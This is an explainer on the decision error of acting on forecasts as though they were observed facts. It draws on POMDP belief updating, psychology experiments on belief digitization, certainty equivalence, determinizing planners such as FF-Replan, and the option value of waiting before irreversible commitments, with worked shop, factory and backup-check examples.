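# Agents that act on forecasts as if they had already come true

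## What it means to take a forecast for a fact

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is commonly anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses what to do, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. Agents that plan depend on forecasts because they can't observe the results of an action before taking it. An agent takes a forecast for a fact when it chooses as though the predicted event had already happened. The mistake is in how the agent uses the forecast, which can itself be good. A family that sells its house because the bank will probably approve the mortgage on the next one may be making this mistake, and so may a program that reports a payment as complete because it has sent the request.

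Suppose a shop expects 50 units of a product on Tuesday. The supplier's van is on time nine times in ten; when it is late, nothing arrives until Thursday. On Monday the shop promises all 50 units to customers for Tuesday. Whether that promise is a mistake depends on what the shop stands to gain and lose, and on how it decided.

### How an agent observes, predicts and acts

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot navigating an office building with unreliable wheels and sensors. A component called the state estimator combines each observation with the robot's last action and previous belief to produce a new belief, which is a probability for each place the robot might be. A second component, the policy, picks an action based on that belief. The action changes the world, the robot receives another observation,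 and the loop repeats. An agent that plans also predicts what each available action would lead to before it chooses one, so its full cycle is to observe, estimate the state, predict, choose and act. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) starts from the same loop and places the predictive model inside it, as the part that lets an agent work out what is true now and imagine what could come next.

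Observations enter this loop at one point. Forecasts enter at two, and the less obvious of them is inside the state estimator. Its rule for updating a belief is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

Here b(s) is the old probability of being in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′. The sum is a forecast of where the agent should be after acting. O(s′, a, o) is the chance of receiving observation o if the agent is in s′, and multiplying by it corrects the forecast using what the agent observed. The divisor only makes the probabilities add up to one.

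Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a corridor of four squares, the third of which is the goal and looks different from the rest. A move east works nine times in ten and otherwise takes the robot west. Suppose the robot could be in any of the other three squares, moves east and sees no goal. Its belief becomes 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. If it moves east again and still sees no goal, these become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot remains uncertain until it sees the goal. Suppose instead that the robot knows it is in the second square, moves east and records that it is at the goal. If it sees no goal, it is actually in the first square, two squares from its recorded position.

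A forecast is a statement about something not yet observed, with a probability attached or implied. The event may already have happened. If a delivery has arrived but nobody has checked, "the goods are in" is still a forecast. An observation is information received from the world, such as a sensor reading, a delivery notice or a database record. Observations can be wrong too, but they at least give the agent a chance to find out that it was mistaken. A commitment is an action that uses up resources or closes off options. An irreversible action is a commitment that the agent cannot undo, or can undo only with enough loss or effort to matter to the decision.

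### The error and a test for it

An agent takes a forecast for a fact when it chooses or commits as if it had already observed the predicted event, and would change its choice if reminded that the event is still open and allowed to weigh both outcomes. The second condition is needed because the best choice is often the same whether the event is certain or merely likely.

Say the shop earns £10 on each unit it sells, and each broken promise costs it £30 in refunds and lost custom. If it offered the goods "subject to delivery" instead of promising them, ten of the fifty customers would go elsewhere.

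| | Van on time (0.9) | Van late (0.1) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise all 50 | £500 | −£1,500 | £300 |
| Offer subject to delivery | £400 | £0 | £360 |

Promising all 50 is best if the goods are already on the shelf, but while the van is still on the road, the cautious offer is worth £60 more on average. Being reminded that the goods have not arrived changes the choice, so the shop that promised all 50 took the forecast for a fact.

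Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, distinguish acting as if a proposition is true from treating it as true. An agent acts as if a proposition is true when it does what would be best on the supposition that it is true. It treats the proposition as true when it evaluates its options by the procedure it would use if the proposition were given. An agent can do one without the other. Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, describes two baseball fans who can choose between $50 if the Red Sox win this year's World Series and $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004. Sully takes it as given that the Red Sox won in 2004, and sees at once that the second bet cannot do worse. Mack thinks they very likely won in 2004 but wonders whether it was 2005, so he weighs the chances. He picks the same bet as Sully, so an onlooker could not tell from their choices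 which of them took the 2004 win as given.

Sully's way of thinking is sometimes necessary, because agents have to treat some uncertain things as settled. Ross and Schroeder give the case of Renzo, who is choosing a train to return a rented DVD before the shop closes. He could allow for a change in the fare or a mugging on the way, but if he allowed for everything, the shop would close before he decided. A sensible agent stops treating uncertain things as settled when the stakes rise, as Sarah does in their other example. She has heard which sandwich in the refrigerator is almond butter and which is peanut butter, and she hands the almond one to a friend without hesitating. For a nephew with a severe peanut allergy, she picks the tuna, which she can recognise by sight, although her evidence about the other two is the same.

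An agent may also adopt an assumption knowingly. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that it can be reasonable to accept a proposition for one purpose and not for another. If idle staff can easily do something else, the shop can assume the van will come when it draws up Tuesday's staff rota and still refuse to promise customers the goods.

### Three forms of the error

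The simplest way to take a forecast for a fact is to treat a likely outcome as certain. The shop's manager knows that the van is late one time in ten, and would say so if asked, but plans using only the "on time" column of the table.

People do something very similar in experiments. Johnson and Hill (2017), in *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*, told participants that a government would probably raise public spending, and what each possible decision would mean for the stock market. Participants put the likelier decision at about 83%. When the experimenters changed the effect that the less likely decision would have on the market, the average forecast of a rise only moved from 28.8% to 30.3%. It should have reached 37.6%, given the participants' own probabilities. In a later version, the experimenters told participants that the less likely decision had a 30% chance, and participants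 still ignored it. Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020), in *Belief digitization*, report the same pattern across eight studies, in which people grant that the less plausible hypothesis might be true but leave it out of their predictions.

These participants, however, were only making predictions and did not have to act on them. Chen, Ross and Murphy (2014), in *Decision making under uncertain categorization*, asked people to choose an action. In one story, a professor can bring only one careers book to a meeting with a student, who is 65% likely to be a science major and otherwise studies business. The Smith book is useful to 65% of science majors but only 3% of business majors, while the Jones book is useful to 41% and 78%. Someone who considers only the likelier major would choose Smith, but weighing both majors favors Jones, which has a 54% chance of being useful, against 43% for Smith.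 Participants tended to consider both majors, which is better than the prediction studies would suggest. But they also did so when the uncertainty was too small to change the best choice. A reminder can therefore lead people to abandon a sound choice as well as an unsound one, so the test must be based on what a proper weighing would recommend, which may differ from how a particular person reacts to the reminder.

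A second error is to record a predicted state as an observed one. On Monday evening, somebody at the shop changes "50 on order" to "50 in stock" to save time in the morning. On Tuesday, an assistant reads the record and promises 50 units. The assistant has rounded nothing up and has reasoned correctly from the record. Reminding the assistant that deliveries are uncertain wouldn't help, because nothing on the screen shows that these units have yet to be delivered. If the record is changed back to "on order", the promise no longer looks sensible. In terms of the updating rule, the shop has kept the forecast and skipped the multiplication by O. Planners who use rollouts, chains of predictions in which each predicted state is the input for the next, run a related risk at every step. In stock control, goods ordered but not yet received are called the supply line. Mistakes about it contribute to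 the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass from the retailer up to the factory.

In the remaining form, the agent treats the forecast as independent of the action it takes on it. This mistake is subtler, because an agent can make it while weighing its probabilities carefully. Suppose the supplier's nine-in-ten record comes entirely from weeks in which the manager rang on Monday to confirm. This week she considers delivery as good as settled and does not ring, so the supplier serves other customers first. If the chance of a punctual van falls to seven in ten, the promise of 50 units now loses £100 on average, while the cautious offer still earns £280. Decision tables like the one above make this mistake easy. As Ross and Schroeder explain, their columns stand for ways the world might be whichever act the agent chooses, but here the act changes the columns' probabilities.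 One remedy is to make a separate forecast for each action, which here gives nine in ten with the call and seven in ten without it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) recommends such conditional forecasts for performative prediction, the setting in which acting on a forecast changes the outcome it forecasts.

### Bad forecasts, fair bets and insurance

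A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. Poor calibration is a different fault from taking a forecast for a fact, and either can occur without the other. If the manager believes the van is on time 97% of the time and weighs both outcomes, she will promise all 50 units, because by her figures the promise is worth £440 and the cautious offer £388. If the true rate is 90%, she has reasoned correctly from a wrong number, and better delivery records would correct it. Better records would not help a manager who already knows the true rate but ignores the 10% chance that the van will be late.

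Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes a forecast's quality, which is how well it matches what is later observed, from its value, which is how much it benefits decision makers. A forecast can lose its value while its quality stays the same. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, compared a single forecast of rain or no rain with an ensemble, which gives a probability, for Europe in the summer of 2014. For users whose precautions were either very cheap or very expensive relative to the possible loss, the single forecast was no more useful than knowing how often it usually rains. The ensemble helped a much wider range of users. The two forecasts came from different systems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rounding up, but it fits the shop's case, where an unqualified "the van will come" leaves out the probability that the decision depends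 on.

Palmer and Richardson also give the rule that a precaution costing C and preventing a loss L is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss exceeds C/L. Someone who minds a soaking ten times as much as carrying an umbrella should carry one whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. At 30% she will look as though she were sure of rain, but she would still carry the umbrella if reminded that it may stay dry, so she passes the test. For the shop, caution costs £100 if the van is on time and saves £1,500 if it is late, so it is worthwhile once the chance of lateness exceeds 100/1,600, or about 6%. If the supplier were late only three times in a hundred, promising outright would be reasonable, and would still have been reasonable if the van then came late.

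Insurance can look even stranger, because the agent prepares for something it does not expect. A governor may evacuate a city ahead of a hurricane that will probably miss it. The shop might pay another wholesaler £80 to hold 50 units in reserve at the same price. It could then promise everything and earn £420 whether or not the van came, which beats both rows of the table. It would do so even though it would not need the reserve in nine weeks out of ten. Telling the manager that the van will probably arrive would not change her mind, because she has already taken that into account.

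### When the forecast was right and the decision was wrong

Suppose the shop promises all 50 units, without a reserve, and the van arrives on Tuesday morning. Every customer leaves satisfied and the shop makes £500, which is £100 more than the cautious offer would have brought in. The forecast gave the true rate, nine in ten, and the likelier event occurred. The decision was still poor, because on Monday the shop accepted a one-in-ten chance of losing £1,500 to make an extra £100.

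People often judge a decision by its outcome, even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who held that the judgement of a decision "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". The two researchers asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 to 3, including a physician's choice to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the students were given the same odds in both cases. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the effect again, even among those who said that outcomes should not count.

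Outcomes can be evidence about the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can be a fair reason for suspicion when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, and a run of late vans would be a good reason to revise the nine in ten. But the shop's mistake usually earns it more money. If each week is independent of the last, a manager who promises outright every Monday has about a one-in-three chance of ten punctual Tuesdays in a row. She would then earn £5,000 over those weeks, compared with £4,000 from the cautious offer.

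## Planning for the most likely outcome

A manager who plans from the "on time" column alone considers only one of the two things that could happen on Tuesday. Economists, engineers and programmers do this on purpose, because a problem with one possible future is much easier to solve than one with many. Some plan for the mean of the forecast, and others plan for its most likely outcome. Either shortcut can lead to the same action as fully weighing the odds, but it can also lead to a much worse one.

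### When the mean is enough

Suppose that demand for a product will be either 50 or 150 units, with equal chance. An analyst must name a single figure, and her penalty is the square of her error. If she names the mean, 100, she is out by 50 either way and pays 2,500. If she names 50, she pays nothing half the time and 10,000 the other half, which averages 5,000. Under this penalty the mean is the best answer for any forecast, as the lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024) prove in a few lines. Write W for the uncertain quantity, m for its mean and a for the chosen figure. Then

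E[(a − W)²] = (a − m)² + E[(W − m)²]

where E stands for the average over all outcomes. The cross term drops out because deviations from the mean average to zero. The choice of a affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest when a equals m. The second term is the variance of W, and no choice can reduce it.

A decision problem has the property of certainty equivalence if acting on the mean forecast as if it were certain gives the best action. Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil (1957) established this property for sequences of decisions. Theil's *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* showed that, under some conditions, the best action in the first period is the one that would be best if every uncertain quantity were sure to equal its mean. The result covers only the first period, because by the second a good planner has new information and can use it.

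Engineers rely on the property in linear control, the theory of steering a system, such as a heated room, towards a target. It holds under two strict conditions. The next state must be a linear function of the current state and the action, plus a random disturbance that the action does not influence. The penalty must rise with the square of the deviation from the target and the square of the effort used to correct it.

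The QuantEcon lecture *Certainty Equivalence* models a system in which 90% of any deviation persists into the next period unless the controller acts. Each period's cost is the squared deviation plus the squared correction, and costs are discounted by 5% per period. The best correction is about 0.52 times the current deviation, however large the disturbances are and even if there are none. Disturbances with a standard deviation of 1 add about 28 to the expected total cost, and those with a standard deviation of 3 add about 252. A controller that treated the future as certain would therefore choose the right corrections but underestimate the expected total cost by these amounts.

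Hansen and Sargent show in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* that decision makers who doubt their own model can still separate forecasting from choosing. The doubts change how they should forecast, but not the other step, in which they optimize as if the future were known.

A penalty that treats errors in both directions alike may not be enough to justify acting on the mean if it isn't squared. *Certainty equivalence* proves that when the penalty is the size of the error, acting on the mean can lead to an average penalty up to three times the lowest possible. In one of its examples, with numbers filled in, the outcome is −1 ninety-nine times in a hundred and +99 otherwise, so the mean is 0. The agent has to choose between −1 and +1. Both are equally far from the mean, so the mean gives no reason to prefer either, but the average penalty is 1 for choosing −1 and 2.96 for choosing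 +1. A planner who went by the most likely outcome would have correctly chosen −1.

### Ordering for average demand

A shop's profit rarely falls with the square of the forecast error. Suppose the forecast is the same, with demand equally likely to be 50 or 150, and the shop must order before it knows which. Each unit costs £6 and sells for £10, and unsold units are worthless.

| Order | Demand is 50 | Demand is 150 | Average profit |
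|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | £200 | £200 | £200 |
| 100 units | −£100 | £400 | £150 |
| 150 units | −£400 | £600 | £100 |

A manager correctly forecasts mean demand of 100 units, treats that forecast as certain, and orders 100. She expects to sell them all for a profit of £400, which is the most this order can earn. On average it earns £150, which is £50 less than the more cautious order of 50 units.

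Each unit beyond the fiftieth costs £6 and sells only half the time, bringing in £5 on average, so the shop should stop at 50. If the price were £14, each extra unit would bring in £7 on average and the shop should order 150. The best order switches from 50 to 150 as the price passes £12, and ordering 100 isn't better than both at any price.

Planning for the most likely outcome can also lead the manager to order too much. If the chance of high demand rose to 55%, she would order 150 units and earn £150 on average, while ordering 50 would still earn £200. Each extra unit would bring in £5.50 on average, which is still less than it costs.

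### A planner that ignores the odds

Automated planning is the use of programs to find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. This can be very fast when every action has one known result, but when results depend on chance, exact methods may have to consider an enormous number of states. Most entrants to the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition, in 2004, reasoned about the probabilities, and they lost to a program that ignored them. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, explain how that program worked.

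FF-Replan first rewrites the problem so that each action has only one result. In the version that won, this is the action's most probable result. It then passes the simplified problem to FF, an existing planner for problems without chance, which returns a complete list of actions. FF-Replan carries out the actions in order and compares each new state with the one the plan predicted. If they differ, it calls FF again from the actual state, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. In Blocksworld, where the task is to build towers of blocks, the program may drop a block on the table. FF-Replan doesn't plan for this in advance, but makes a new plan after it happens.

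FF-Replan treats its forecasts as facts when it chooses an action, but it never records a predicted state as an observed one. The competition's server sent it the true state after every action. Some robots that plan with learned models limit the effect of wrong forecasts in much the same way, by observing the actual state after they act.

In 2004 each planner had 15 minutes to make 30 attempts at each problem. Fourteen of the problems involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes, and the winning version of FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 attempts on twelve of them. It never reached the goal on the other two, apparently because FF took too long. It did much worse on problems where an accident could make the goal unreachable. In one driving problem, only one of two routes had spare tyres, and a flat tyre without a spare ended the attempt. FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of 30 attempts,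 while another entrant reached it in all 30.

Planning for the most likely outcome can also make a program too pessimistic. In one travel problem, the traveller could finish the journey only by repeating an action with a very small chance of success until it worked. Because the action was most likely to do nothing, FF-Replan left success out of its simplified problem. That problem then had no solution, and FF-Replan failed all 30 attempts.

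Yoon and colleagues also built a version that turns every possible result into an action of its own, as though the planner could pick whichever result it wanted. This version solved the travel problem every time. It was not an official entrant in 2006, but when its makers ran it on that year's problems, it beat the official winner in eight of the nine domains. Some of the success rates were:

| 2006 domain | FF-Replan, any result | FF-Replan, likeliest result | Official winner |
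|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno (travel) | 100% | 7% | 27% |
| Blocksworld | 86% | 77% | 63% |
| Drive | 71% | 0% | 56% |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 52% | 52% | 43% |
| Schedule | 51% | 0% | 54% |

FF-Replan's makers attributed the result to the speed of FF and to competition problems that seldom tested the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. They did not conclude that planners can do without probabilities. In Exploding Blocksworld, a block can blow up and destroy the table or another block. On the 2004 version, the two forms of FF-Replan succeeded 3 and 5 times in 30, and no other planner succeeded at all. Allowing for explosions mattered much less in the 2006 version. Many of that year's tyre problems needed no careful choice of route, and FF-Replan seems to have been lucky on those that did.

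### The climber on the roof

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, analysed which problems this kind of planner fails on. Their simplest example, retold in the explainer *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls out, someone will certainly put the ladder back. The person could also climb down without it, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall.

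A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome assumes that the climb will succeed. On that assumption, climbing down alone is the shorter plan, so the planner chooses it. Replanning doesn't help, because nothing shows that the plan has gone wrong until the fall.

A dead end, in this analysis, is a state from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal. Ignoring probabilities hurts a planner when it can choose between routes to the goal and one action is more likely than another to end in a dead end, though either might succeed. If every route carries the same risk, a planner that ignores the risk does as well as any other. If an action can never lead to the goal, even a planner that ignores the odds will leave it out. The roof and the choice between the two roads both meet these conditions. Ordinary Blocksworld does not, because the worst that can happen is a dropped block.

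Letting the planner assume any possible result also fails on the roof, because it assumes the descent will be safe. A more careful simplification penalizes plans that rely on unlikely results. The penalty for each result is the negative logarithm of its probability, so the plan with the lowest total penalty is the single most probable path. Calling for help is certain and has no penalty, while the solo descent has a penalty of about 0.51, so the planner calls for help.

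This rule also has a weakness, because it compares individual paths without adding up their probabilities. Suppose one road splits at random into two safe lanes, each with a 50% chance, while another road is fatal 40% of the time. An agent following the rule would take the second road, because its 60% chance of survival is higher than the 50% chance of either safe lane.

Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, point out that methods of this kind can produce plans arbitrarily worse than the best available. Their planner divides each action's possible results into primary ones and exceptions. It uses the true probabilities until a set number of exceptions has occurred, then assumes that no more will happen. The version of FF-Replan that won in 2004 is the extreme case, with one primary result for each action and no exceptions allowed for. Allowing for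 a single exception would be enough to save the climber, since the fall is the first thing that can go wrong. In the paper's experiments, planning for some exceptions improved on the standard method in some problems, as did keeping more than one primary result. The experiments also showed that the most likely result is not always the best one to keep.

### Planning over sampled futures

Another fix, called hindsight optimization, is to keep the fast planner but run it on many possible futures instead of one. *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) applied this method to competition-style problems, and the resulting planner beat FF-Replan on many of them.

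The program samples futures by drawing random numbers that fix in advance how every action would turn out at every step, up to some limit. Nothing in a sampled future is left to chance, so FF can solve it. For each action available now, the program plans from every state the action might lead to, in every sampled future, and averages the costs for each state. It then weights these averages by the probability of each state and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. On the roof, the solo descent has a 40% chance of leading to a state from which no plan reaches the ground alive. The program calls for help because every plan that begins that way succeeds.

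Yoon, Ruml and colleagues (2010) acknowledge in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for Online Probabilistic Planning* that these estimates can be too optimistic, because the planner makes its later choices in each sampled future using full information about what will happen. In the ordering problem, suppose a trader must pay £300 for a market stall today and place the order tomorrow, still without knowing demand. If demand is 50, the planner orders 50 and makes £200. If demand is 150, it orders 150 and makes £600. The average is £400, which is more than the rent, so the stall looks worthwhile. But the trader can't match her order to demand in this way. The best she can do is order 50 and make £200, so renting the stall loses her £100.

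The method evaluates its next action properly, so it would correctly choose 50 units if the order were the first step. But it still treats the forecast as fact in the steps after that.

It also takes a lot of computation, since the work grows with both the number of available actions and the number of sampled futures. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues save time by considering only actions that begin the best plan in at least one sampled future, and they give an example where this goes wrong. A safe action reaches the goal in two steps. Several risky actions reach it in one, but each has an even chance of leading to a dead end. With ten risky actions, at least one will work in all but about one future in a thousand. The best plan in those futures begins with a risky action, so the planner may never evaluate the safe one.

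### How people handle a second possibility

Few people on the roof would overlook the possibility of falling. But when the less likely outcome isn't frightening, most people consider only the most likely one, as the 2004 version of FF-Replan did. The participants in Johnson and Hill's economic experiments ignored the less likely policy, and psychologists have found the same habit in much simpler tasks.

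In *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, Murphy, Chen and Ross (2012) showed people drawings by several children. In one set, Federico had drawn seven squares and Cyrus four. Most of Federico's squares were one colour, but another colour was more common across both boys' squares. The experimenters described a newly found square and asked who had most likely drawn it, how probable that was, and what colour it would be. Participants gave the likelier child a probability of about 70%, so they knew they might be wrong, but only 34% of their colour predictions took both children into account.

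Some of those answers were probably mistakes. When the experimenters altered the drawings so that the second child gave no support to the less obvious colour, people still chose it about 12% of the time. Allowing for such errors, Murphy and colleagues estimate that people combined the possibilities in around a quarter of responses.

Telling people about the second possibility showed no sign of helping. When the experimenters stated that a drawing was, say, 67% likely to be by one child and 33% likely to be by another, 32% of predictions took both children into account, compared with 47% under the usual questions. With 15 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Asking participants to write down a probability for every child raised the figure from 34% to 69%. The researchers think that working out a probability keeps the second possibility in mind when people make the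 prediction. Even when two children were equally likely, more than half of the predictions followed just one, whom the participant had picked more or less arbitrarily.

Zhu and Murphy (2013), in *Influence of Emotionally Charged Information on Category-Based Induction*, tested how a dangerous alternative affects people's predictions. In one of their stories, a doctor tells Brian that his sore throat is almost certainly a minor infection but might be something else, which was a cold for some readers and throat cancer for others. Readers then judged how likely he was to need surgery or to have a fever. Across the stories, after a correction for what the most likely category alone would suggest, mentioning a dangerous alternative raised the ratings of outcomes that fitted it by about 10 percentage points. A harmless alternative raised the ratings of its own outcomes by about 3 points, which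 was not statistically reliable.

A dangerous explanation did not always make people more accurate. When the researchers rewrote the stories so that the dangerous explanation was the probable one, participants named it as the most likely only 34% of the time. In one rewritten story, Brian's doctor thought he probably had cancer, but many participants decided he had a cold or an infection.

In those experiments by Chen and colleagues, people choosing an action, such as which careers book to bring, considered the second category more often, even when it should have made no difference. They chose the option that was best when both categories were counted 56% of the time, and still chose it 24% of the time when the main category was at least 90% certain. A second version added a third option to distinguish weighing both categories from betting on the unlikely one. The figures rose to 70% and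 34%, although participants had to correctly state the probability of at least the likelier category before choosing.

Chen and colleagues subtract the smaller figure from the larger in each version and estimate that people properly weighed the categories in about 25–40% of cases, not much more often than in the prediction experiments. They suspect that the layout accounts for much of the apparent improvement, because participants saw every percentage side by side and tended to average whatever was on the screen. A decision table makes the less likely column harder to forget, but people may still give it the wrong weight.

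### When the shortcut is sound

Under a squared penalty, acting on the mean is best even if the forecast is lopsided. Under other penalties that treat errors in both directions alike, such as the absolute size of the error, it is also safe if the forecast is symmetric. At a price of £12, the shop loses £6 on each unsold unit and forgoes £6 on each missed sale. Every order from 50 to 150 units earns £300 on average, so the manager can order 100 and do as well as with any other order. She would still be wrong to expect the £600 she would calculate from her single forecast, and a second commitment based on that figure could ruin her.

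When losses are lopsided, the best choice depends on which errors the agent can correct later. At the original price of £10, suppose the wholesaler will send more units at £6 as soon as demand is clear, but won't take any back. A shop that starts with 50 units now makes £200 if demand is low and £600 if it is high. Its average is £400, compared with £200 when it couldn't reorder, and the gain is an example of the value of waiting. A shop that starts with enough stock for mean demand also makes £600 if demand is high, but loses £100 if demand is low, so it averages £250. Because the shop can correct a shortage but not a surplus, it should start low. If the wholesaler also gave full refunds, both shops would average £400 and the size of the first order would no longer matter.

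A planner that corrects its mistakes only after they happen usually has to use extra actions to repair them. In the 2006 Blocksworld problems, FF-Replan took 73 actions on average when it succeeded, while FOALP, a rival planner that solved every problem, took 37. Picking up dropped blocks may account for only part of that gap.

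## Irreversible commitments and the value of waiting

A shop that can reorder should start with a small order, because it can make up a shortage later. A firm deciding whether to build a steel plant has more to lose from a wrong guess. As Pindyck (1990) explains in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, such a plant can only make steel, so if demand for steel falls, other steel companies will pay little for it and the firm can't get its money back. The firm can often put off the decision, though. The value of waiting is what an agent gains by delaying a commitment until it knows more, minus what it loses by delaying.

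### Three premises

The argument for waiting holds only if the agent can't undo the commitment, relevant information will arrive, and the decision can wait until then. An agent that can undo its action may as well act now and correct itself afterwards. If no new information is coming, waiting only postpones the same gamble. If the chance to act is about to disappear, the agent has to decide based on the odds it has.

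Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying whether to develop wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974) open *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* with another economist's complaint that studies of pollution damage had "treated a stochastic or probabilistic phenomenon as being deterministic". In their own problem, which Fisher (1997) restates in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, a planner can preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods, but development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the planner learns what each use is worth.

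Let D be the second-period benefit of development and P the benefit of preservation. A planner who has left the land alone can pick the better use once the values are known, so the expected benefit is E[max(D, P)]. A planner who replaces the uncertain benefits with their means calculates max(E[D], E[P]) instead. Suppose development will be worth 10 and preservation either 0 or 18, with equal chance. The planner who uses means compares 10 with 9 and values the second period at 10. The planner who expects to learn the values first will develop if preservation is worth 0 and preserve if it is worth 18, for an average of 14.

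The average value for a planner who expects to learn is never lower than the value calculated from the means, because choosing after the information arrives is at least as good as choosing before. The difference, here 4, is what the information is worth to someone who has kept the land undeveloped. Anyone who plans from the means ignores this difference and so develops too readily. Fisher concedes that planning this way "may seem irrational" and counts himself among the generations of analysts who did it. Claude Henry published the same result in 1974 and called it the irreversibility effect.

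### The factory

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the argument to business investment in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. The book introduces it with the example of a factory that costs $1,600, takes no time to build, and makes one unit a year for ever at no further cost. A unit sells for $200 now. Next year the price will rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, $1 a year for ever, starting next year, is worth $10 today, so $300 a year is worth $3,000 and $100 a year is worth $1,000.

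| In today's money | Price rises to $300 | Price falls to $100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $1,600 | −$400 | $600 |
| Build next year whatever happens | $1,545 | −$455 | $545 |
| Build next year only if the price rises | $1,545 | $0 | $773 |

A firm that waits a year to build gives up the first year's $200 but keeps its $1,600 for another year, which is worth $145, so delay alone costs it about $55. Waiting also lets the firm stay out if the price falls, which saves it $455 half the time, or about $227 on average. The value of waiting is this average saving minus the cost of delay, about $173.

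A manager who treats next year's mean price of $200 as certain will value building now at $600 and waiting at $545, so she will build today. Her figure for building now is correct, because the factory's income is proportional to the price. Her figure for waiting is too low because it leaves out the firm's option not to build if the price falls. If reminded that the price is still uncertain, she would wait, which shows that she had mistaken the forecast for a fact.

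Waiting is better even if the firm doesn't mind risk. Pindyck uses the same example with all amounts halved and supposes that the firm could remove all the risk by selling its output in advance on a futures market. The factory is worth exactly as much as before, and waiting is still better. He traces the mistake of building now to the rule that business schools usually teach, which is to invest whenever the expected income is worth at least as much as the outlay. Investing uses up the option to wait, so the firm should count the value of that option as part of the cost. Building today therefore costs $1,600 plus the $773 that the option is worth, which is more than the $2,200 that the expected income is worth. A firm following the textbook rule would build any factory costing up to $2,200, although waiting is better whenever the cost is above about $1,283.

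Fisher argues that this option value and the one from the wilderness problem are the same quantity. Both rest on the same reasoning, but in the factory example the first is $173 and the second is $227, because only the first subtracts the cost of delay.

Ben Bernanke pointed out in a 1983 paper on investment and the business cycle that the case for waiting depends only on the bad outcomes. In the factory example, if the higher price were $400 instead of $300, building now would be worth $1,100 and waiting $1,273, so waiting would still be worth $173 more. If the lower price were $50 instead of $100, that advantage would grow to $423. A firm that waits can still build if the price rises, so a larger possible rise gives it no reason to build sooner.

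Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel (1986) dropped the single date on which everything becomes clear. In their model, which Pindyck also presents, a project's value drifts up and down at random for ever, and the firm has to choose the moment to invest. It should wait until the value reaches a set multiple of the cost. In the simplest case, where the income lost by waiting a year equals the interest rate r times the project's value, the multiple is

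V\*/I = β/(β − 1), with β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

Here V\* is the value at which the firm should invest, I is the cost, and σ measures how much the value typically changes in a year. At an interest rate of 4%, the firm should wait until the value reaches 1.4 times the cost if σ is 10%, twice the cost if σ is 20%, and 3.7 times the cost if σ is 40%. As σ shrinks towards zero, the multiple falls to one and the textbook rule holds.

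### When to check first

The factory's owners have to wait for next year's price because nobody knows it yet. Often the fact in question is already settled and the agent only has to look. Suppose an office manager is about to wipe an old server because last night's backup has probably run. Let p be the chance that it did, G the gain from wiping the server if so, L the loss if not, and c the cost of checking. She will leave the server alone if the backup is missing. Then

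- wiping at once is worth pG − (1 − p)L
- checking first is worth pG − c

Checking first is the best option when (1 − p)L and pG are both greater than c. If (1 − p)L is greater than c but pG is not, she should leave the server alone without checking. With p = 0.95, G = 100, L = 1,000 and c = 5, wiping at once is worth 45 and checking first is worth 90.

The rule has the same form as the one for carrying an umbrella. She should check when the chance of a missing backup exceeds c/L, which here is one in two hundred. She doesn't need a precise estimate of p, because the check is worth making whether she puts it at 90% or 99%. A manager who treats the forecast as fact has in effect set p to 1, so any check looks like a waste of 5.

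The size of L matters more. If she could restore the files from another copy for 60, the expected loss would fall to 3, less than the check costs, and she should wipe the server without checking. Irreversible actions therefore deserve checks that would be a nuisance before actions that are easy to undo.

Real checks make mistakes. If this one misses one bad backup in ten, checking first is worth 85, because she still has a one-in-two-hundred chance of losing 1,000. If it also rejects one good backup in ten, she loses another 9.5 in forgone gains. Writing m for the share of bad states missed and f for the share of good ones rejected, the check is worth making when

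(1 − p)(1 − m)L > c + pfG

The quality of a check depends on whether it gets information from the world. Suppose she sees on the backup schedule that a backup was due at midnight. The schedule would look the same if the backup had failed, so m is 1. The check leaves her risk unchanged and adds 5 to her average loss, bringing it to 40. Opening a few of the copied files would be a much better check. Some software blocks a step like this until the check has passed.

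### Committing in stages

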